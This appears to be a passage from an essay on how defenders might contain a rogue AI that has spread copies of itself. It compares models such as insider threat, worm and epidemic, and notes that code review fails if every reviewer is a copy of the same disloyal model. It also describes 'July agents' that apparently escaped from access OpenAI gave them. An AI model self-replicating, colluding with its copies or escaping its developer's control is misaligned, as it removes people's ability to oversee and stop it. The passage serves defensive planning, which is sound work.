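If past campaigns are a poor guide for these reasons, defenders should treat the counterinsurgency findings as ideas to test on AI systems, starting with those where a mistake would do serious harm. The arithmetic of false alarms and doubling times would still hold, because it doesn't depend on insurgents.

### Rival models

Insurgency is only one possible comparison. Others lead to different predictions about what would work.

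| Model | What it predicts that insurgency does not | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threat | Limiting the access a developer grants matters more than tips from outside | Copies of a model may all be disloyal together |
| Organised crime | Activity falls when it stops being profitable | An AI may want money only as a means, or not at all |
| Computer worm | Fixing one flaw stops every copy that relies on it | An AI can look for another flaw |
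| Epidemic | Protecting enough machines ends the spread, even if some copies are never found | A virus does not plan its way around a vaccine |
| Invasive species | Eradication is feasible early and rarely later | Weeds do not hide on purpose |

Redwood Research considers insider threat the closest match for an AI working inside its developer's systems. The developer decides what the AI can access and can watch it constantly, which no army can do with a village. But some ordinary defences against insiders would fail. Having a random colleague review each code change works when only a few employees are spies, so it would be useless if every reviewer were a copy of the same disloyal model.

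Berman and Matanock note that police need more information to prosecute an organised crime gang than soldiers need to target an enemy. Defenders would need evidence of the same quality to prosecute a rogue AI's human helpers, but a company can switch off its own machine on suspicion.

The models taken from biology are more useful for planning than for understanding an AI's goals. If each copy of the AI would otherwise produce three more before defenders removed it, protecting two-thirds of the vulnerable machines would reduce that to one, and the network would stop growing. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) found that Californian officials usually eradicated weed infestations smaller than a hectare, but only about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000.

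Defenders could learn which comparison fits by removing one copy and watching the others. If the others change their behaviour, the defenders are facing something that learns, like an insurgency or a criminal gang. If the others carry on as before, the threat may be closer to a worm, and defenders should repair the flaw it exploits before any attempt to negotiate. The July agents began as insiders, with access that OpenAI had given them, so limiting that access would have been the natural defence until they reached the internet.
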